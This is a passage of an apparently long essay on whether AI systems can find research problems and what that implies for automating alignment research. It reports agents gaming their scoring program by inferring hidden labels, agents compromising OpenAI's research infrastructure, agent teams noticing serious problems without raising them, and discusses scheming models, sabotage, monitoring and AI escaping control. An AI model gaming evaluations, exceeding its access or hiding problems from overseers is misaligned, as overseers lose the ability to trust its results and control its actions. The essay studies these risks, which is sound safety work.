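Simon's side has a good answer to part of this objection. Many problems arise as steps towards a larger goal, which also provides a test of whether they were the right problems to work on. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem may discover that she needs another result first, and proving the theorem shows that it was the right result to look for. This gives better solvers many opportunities to find problems. But it doesn't explain where the larger goal came from, and adding a still larger one only postpones the question. People can't trace their goals back forever either,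 since those goals come partly from biology, upbringing and the fields they join. Current systems mostly get their larger goals from people, but that doesn't mean a machine could never have its own.

The Station shows what can happen when the test is missing. One of its questions was how simple neural networks with a memory represent information over time. The agents had to train the networks themselves, so they had more freedom than in the other tasks based on a paper, and they recovered only 41.9% of the source paper's findings. They often worked on improving the networks' memory, which has a clear score, and neglected the harder question of how the networks forget. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

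The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems get better at finding problems as they get better at solving them. In Kanke's experiments, the larger models proposed far more experiments that were sound, valuable and new than the smaller ones did. But GPT-5.4, the strongest model in Tang and Yang's study, had the least varied ideas, and extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5 judge research pitches.

### Late arrival or normal science

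Anthropic is more cautious than Simon. It lists explaining jokes, understanding other people's beliefs and solving linguistic riddles as skills that AI developed late, and thinks taste might be another. It is unsure whether today's training methods can produce the judgement to choose problems. In one of its scenarios, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one can't come from more data and computing, and progress stalls until somebody has a new idea. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving so far.

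That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A list of capabilities that AI gained late leaves out any that it will never gain. Explaining a joke is also much easier to learn from text than choosing a problem, since people have written many explanations and a reader can tell immediately whether one works. And if choosing problems is hard to measure, we can learn little about it from steady progress on things that are easy to measure.

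Cohen, a historian, is more sceptical. In February 2026 he argued that AI's successes belong to what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they already accept. He contrasts this with a question that Benoît Mandelbrot asked in 1967: how long is the coast of Britain? The answer depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter one follows more of the small inlets. Measured with a ruler of length ε, the coast has a length of roughly

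*L* = *F*·ε^(1 − *D*)

where *F* is a constant and *D* describes how jagged the coast is. For Britain's west coast, *D* is about 1.25, so using a ruler a tenth as long makes the coast about 1.8 times longer. The question helped to create fractal geometry. Cohen thinks that a language model trained on everything written before 1966 would never have wondered about it.

He may be right, but the example supports his view less than it seems to. Lewis Fry Richardson had already measured coasts and borders with different rulers, and his results appeared in 1961, so a model trained on text from before 1966 could have had the anomaly in its data. The difficult part would have been recognising that the anomaly called for a new kind of geometry, which people had also failed to do for several years.

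Normal science also involves a lot of problem finding, because somebody has to decide which puzzles to work on. The viral repeats, for example, fit easily into what biologists already know about such systems, so finding them was normal science, yet nobody had asked Claude about repeats. Cohen's view therefore supports a narrower claim than that AI can only solve posed problems. No AI system has yet asked a question that changed how researchers in a field think, though very few scientists ever do so.

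### What would refute the premises

Two of the claims are partly matters of definition. No experiment could refute the idea that a problem has to worry somebody, or that finding a problem counts as a kind of solving. The others are empirical:

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| People set the problem in every success | A system given only a field starts a line of work that specialists take up |
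| A success without a human-set problem would have appeared by now | A count of past attempts shows that hardly anyone gave a system the chance |
| A model can't learn to choose problems without an automatic check | A trained model's choices turn out better than specialists' choices, including in unfashionable areas |
| Finding good problems requires curiosity or a stake | Systems find equally good problems after developers remove anything that acts like either |
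| Better solvers become better finders | Several generations of models improve at posed problems while their choice of problems does not |
| Taste will arrive late, like other skills | The same pattern continues despite serious efforts to train taste |

Anthropic could test part of this with its own database by repeating the search with three briefs, each giving less guidance than the last. The first would be the original, the second would ask for unusual enzymes of any kind, and the third would ask only for something in the data worth studying. Running each brief several times would show whether the finding was luck. Biologists who didn't know which brief had led to which report could then judge the results. At 21.5 hours a run, the computing would take days, although finding out what the discoveries do could take years.

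## What this means for automating alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Part of it is reducing failures that researchers can already measure, such as models deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. Researchers also have to find out what else could go wrong, including in systems that don't exist yet. If AI systems are much better at solving problems they are given than at finding new ones, automation will help far more with the known failures.

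AI labs want to automate alignment research because AI is already speeding up AI development. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help people build more capable systems, and in the other, they can help people make those systems safe. He fears that if AI speeds up development while safety work still depends on people, there won't be enough time for the safety work.

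OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives alignment as one reason for building an automated AI researcher, which the company aims to have by March 2028. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier goal, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Weak models supervising stronger ones

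In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on an alignment problem, and two researchers recovered 23%. The problem is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A weak model stood in for the people and a stronger model for the future system. The stronger model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using only the weak model's judgements.

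Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the original report, scored each training method by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *m* is the strong model's accuracy with the new method, *w* is the weak model's accuracy, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a method that brings *m* to 75% scores 0.75.

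The human score of 0.23 is a weak baseline. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, while the nine agents together spent far longer inventing and testing new ones and had unlimited access to the scoring program. It is impressive that the agents beat well-tuned known methods, but the result doesn't show that they beat what two people could have invented with the same time and resources.

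Besides the problem and the scoring rule, people also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although their score was still almost triple the researchers'. The agents therefore benefited from human direction even on a problem with a clear score.

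The best method also worked on two other tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method used in that test the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the failed transfer is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

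The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one choose that answer. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The team caught and disqualified these entries, but none of the five authors had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

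Anthropic concludes that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, and that the bottleneck could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. But designing a good evaluation requires deciding what matters and how to recognise it, which is most of the work of posing a problem. If Anthropic is right, automation makes it more important to find good problems.

### Ten failures with existing tests

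In August Anthropic reported a larger experiment on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Claude agents tried to reduce ten of them, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and checked the results on public benchmarks. They closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure.

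These methods transferred better than those from the April experiment. They worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

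Some comparisons with people are less impressive than they look. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six safety researchers closed 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one researcher did far better than the average. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run.

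The agents mostly improved ideas from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. That is a sensible way to fix a known failure, and a method doesn't have to be original to make a model safer. But these proposals are little evidence that the agents could have discovered the problem of sycophancy themselves.

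The paper reporting the experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), states that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

### Which safety research is worth doing?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge which alignment research to pursue. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 prompts, each of which described an AI safety concern. Most of the prompts were based on proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, so people had already identified most of the concerns.

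Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test was limited to 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. Models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

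| Who judged | Which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | All preferences, before discussion | 53% |
| Other researchers | Confident preferences, after discussion | 68% |
| Other researchers | The 92 pairs in the test (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The 92 pairs in the test | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The 74 pairs from different prompts | 69% |

Fable 5 was the best of the 19 models, and all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The results are also less certain because the 92 pairs came from just 50 proposals, so a model that misjudges one proposal can lose several points.

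The 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another about as often as coin tosses would. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 of the researchers' disagreements. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about a factual question, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% someone had misread the proposal.

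The result for pairs written for different prompts is the most relevant to problem finding, because those pairs usually involve different concerns. Fable 5's 69% is clearly better than guessing and might not be far below the researchers. Its two scores together imply that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same prompt. One reason seems to be that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt improved models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

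TASTE found that models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, but the test conditions probably limited both. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is very little time for deciding how to spend months of work. The models answered after at most a few thousand tokens of reasoning, without discussing the proposals with anyone. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, so looser limits might change the result.

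A small trial in December 2025 was more realistic. Baig and colleagues picked the two best of 40 proposals from a language model and entered them in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship programme, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. Two proposals are too few to generalize from, and current models are much stronger. But the 37th-place ranking suggests that a model could already write a proposal about as good as the average one from professional researchers, provided people selected the best of its output.

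Researchers have also tested whether models can anticipate the rest of a research project. In a July 2026 experiment, they gave seven models only the main finding from each of four alignment papers and asked them to propose the missing experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of the seven from another.

The difficult paper was about models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles the bad examples in their training data. The five experiments that every model missed involved a separate technique, in which developers openly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. The models proposed sensible variations on the main finding, but none connected it to this technique. The instructions may have discouraged less predictable ideas, because they asked for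 the follow-ups most likely to be in the paper. A better experiment that wasn't in the paper would have received no credit.

The researchers initially reported that two models had memorised one of the papers. A reader pointed out that one of the two, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out two months before that paper. The researchers had checked by asking models whether they recognised the text, and they accepted that this method was unreliable. The mistake probably didn't affect the main results, which are limited more by having only four papers.

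### Who sets the agenda now

People still decide what AI companies study, as far as the public evidence shows. OpenAI classified the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Every type grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for each day of human work.

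Planning's share of the output is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because it would be small even if agents did all the planning. A researcher can decide to study deception in one sentence, while the code for the experiments may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence, as is a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

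A company might keep these decisions because its agents are bad at them, because they are too important to delegate, or because nobody has tried. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, favours the first explanation. He argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. In March he thought it unlikely that AI could replace people in this work within 18 months.

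### The failures nobody has found

These results give some support to the worry that automating alignment research could speed up work on known alignment failures and leave unknown ones undiscovered. AI systems do best on scored tasks, and nobody can write a scored task for a failure they don't know about.

AI agents can fail in ways that researchers don't foresee. Wen and colleagues designed their experiment carefully to prevent cheating and still failed to predict how the agents would cheat. But an unforeseen failure can still be of a familiar kind. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Safety researchers had worried for years about agents doing something like this, so they could have looked for it without knowing exactly how it would happen.

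For the same reason, developers can sometimes write a scored task for finding unknown failures. They can reward an agent for finding any serious misbehaviour, provided they would recognise it. Petri, a tool that Anthropic uses, puts models through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic has also published work on automatically searching for realistic failures in a model's character, and on training models to report behaviours they learned during training.

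Researchers can measure how well such a search works by planting hidden flaws in a model. An agent that finds 18 of 20 planted flaws is probably good at finding flaws of that type. It may still miss a type that nobody thought to plant, or see strange behaviour and not realise that it matters. To notice a failure, an agent needs some expectation of how the system should behave, just as Röntgen needed to know that his screen should not have been glowing.

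AI systems seem to do best on scored tasks. The best models beat human experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, where each task had a score, while most models did no better than chance on TASTE. Anthropic hopes this strength will extend to tasks that are harder to score, such as planning research projects. If agents found a general way for weak models to supervise strong ones, developers could use it to train agents on those tasks. The mixed results on coding and at production scale suggest that such a method is still some way off.

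Even if all three claims are true, people won't necessarily find fewer unknown failures. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that researchers have more time for vaguer and riskier ones. Whether researchers gain that time depends on how long it takes to check the agents' work. Suppose a team spends 70 hours a week on known failures and 30 looking for new ones. If agents take over the known failures and checking their work takes 20 hours, the team has 80 hours to look for new ones. But if the agents produce so much that checking it takes 90 hours, the team has only 10.

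Faster AI development could use up the benefit too. Suppose each new model introduces *n* unknown failures, people find *h* of them a month, and *T* months pass before the next model. The number still unfound when the next model arrives is

*u* = *n* − *hT*

If each model has six new failures, searchers find one a month, and models come out six months apart, the searchers just keep up. If AI cuts the time between models to three months, three failures from each model go unfound. In this formula, having agents fix known failures faster doesn't reduce that number, so the only ways to catch up are to search faster or release models more slowly.

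*Alignment is not solved* suggests making up for agents' poor taste by letting them pursue many ideas, including ones a person with better taste would reject, then filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. This should help, because a surprising result is usually easier to recognise than a promising question. But repeating an experiment only shows whether the result is real. Someone still has to notice that it matters, and agents working in teams have sometimes seen a serious problem and not raised it.

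### Can people check the research?

Carlsmith thinks we have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. So if people could build a safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have its help in building the superintelligence.

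His optimism depends on how people evaluate different types of research. Work aimed at improving a number, such as a benchmark score, is the easiest to judge. Ordinary science is harder, but scientists have a good record of judging it through experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting how future AI will behave, is harder still, because people mostly have to evaluate it by thinking about it.

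Carlsmith believes that a lot of alignment research is ordinary science. He would automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of checking conceptual work, for example by studying how models behave on tasks that people can't easily judge. People could supervise the research throughout. He accepts that the plan could fail, for instance if AI systems sabotage the research or companies don't allow enough time.

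Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are less confident, even about systems that aren't trying to sabotage anything. They worry that people will make systematic mistakes when judging the research, and that training on those judgements will teach agents to produce errors that people don't notice. Later experiments eventually expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous system that is already deployed.

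Individually sound papers can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Agents then produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one untested assumption, they might deserve no more weight than a single paper, which would leave the chance at 33%.

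The danger in this example is that nobody has asked whether the shared assumption is true. Another hundred papers that make the same assumption wouldn't help. Bowkis and colleagues say that steering a whole body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, is an important task that is hard to supervise. They also expect agents to share more errors than people do, because copies of a model have the same training.

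Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that conceptual research is difficult to evaluate, and Bowkis and colleagues propose research that could make automation safer. They disagree mainly about how much experiments on current systems can help. Carlsmith expects them to help a great deal with checking the rest of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues stress that an experiment can only measure a stand-in for what we care about, and that someone has to judge how well the result applies to a more capable system.

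Carlsmith also expects that an AI capable of escaping human control would be capable of first-rate alignment research. The evidence on problem finding gives some reason to doubt this. Developers can easily score attempts to break into a computer, so a system could become very good at breaking in long before it became good at choosing research problems. There might then be a period when AI systems are dangerous but can't yet do the most important parts of alignment research.

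### Dividing the work or delegating the agenda

People currently pose the problems and AI systems solve them, so people need evidence that the solutions work outside the tests the systems trained on. The August experiment provides some, although it didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. People also have to catch cheating. In that experiment, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records, often because the agent had revealed its plan in its reasoning. Future agents may reveal less, which would make cheating harder to catch.

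This arrangement also depends on people finding new failures quickly enough, which is harder to check because nobody knows how many there are. Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and one of their methods could help. Suppose people and agents search the same model separately. People find 12 failures, agents find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is

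*N* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two searches found 16 different failures between them, so about four are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If people and agents overlook the same kinds of failure, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Using several copies of one model for the searches would make the estimate especially unreliable.

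Letting AI systems choose which problems to study requires much stronger evidence than letting them solve assigned ones. People can often tell from test results when an agent has solved a problem badly, but if it chooses the wrong problems, every project may succeed while a serious danger goes unstudied. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents may eventually invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that relies on it.

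A company considering this step would want to know whether its systems choose problems at least as well as experienced researchers do. TASTE is a start, but it compares opinions about proposals that nobody carried out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from projects that finished after the agents' training ended, then comparing how agents and people continue the work. To test how well each group chooses problems, researchers would need to give both only what the field knew before the project began.

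Experiments in which agents cheat offer an easier test. Before running one, researchers could describe the set-up to several models and human experts, and ask each to list the ways it might go wrong. Afterwards, they could compare the lists with what the agents did. The five researchers who ran the April study would have listed none of the tricks their agents used. A model that regularly predicted such tricks, without also listing hundreds of false alarms, would have found problems that experts missed.
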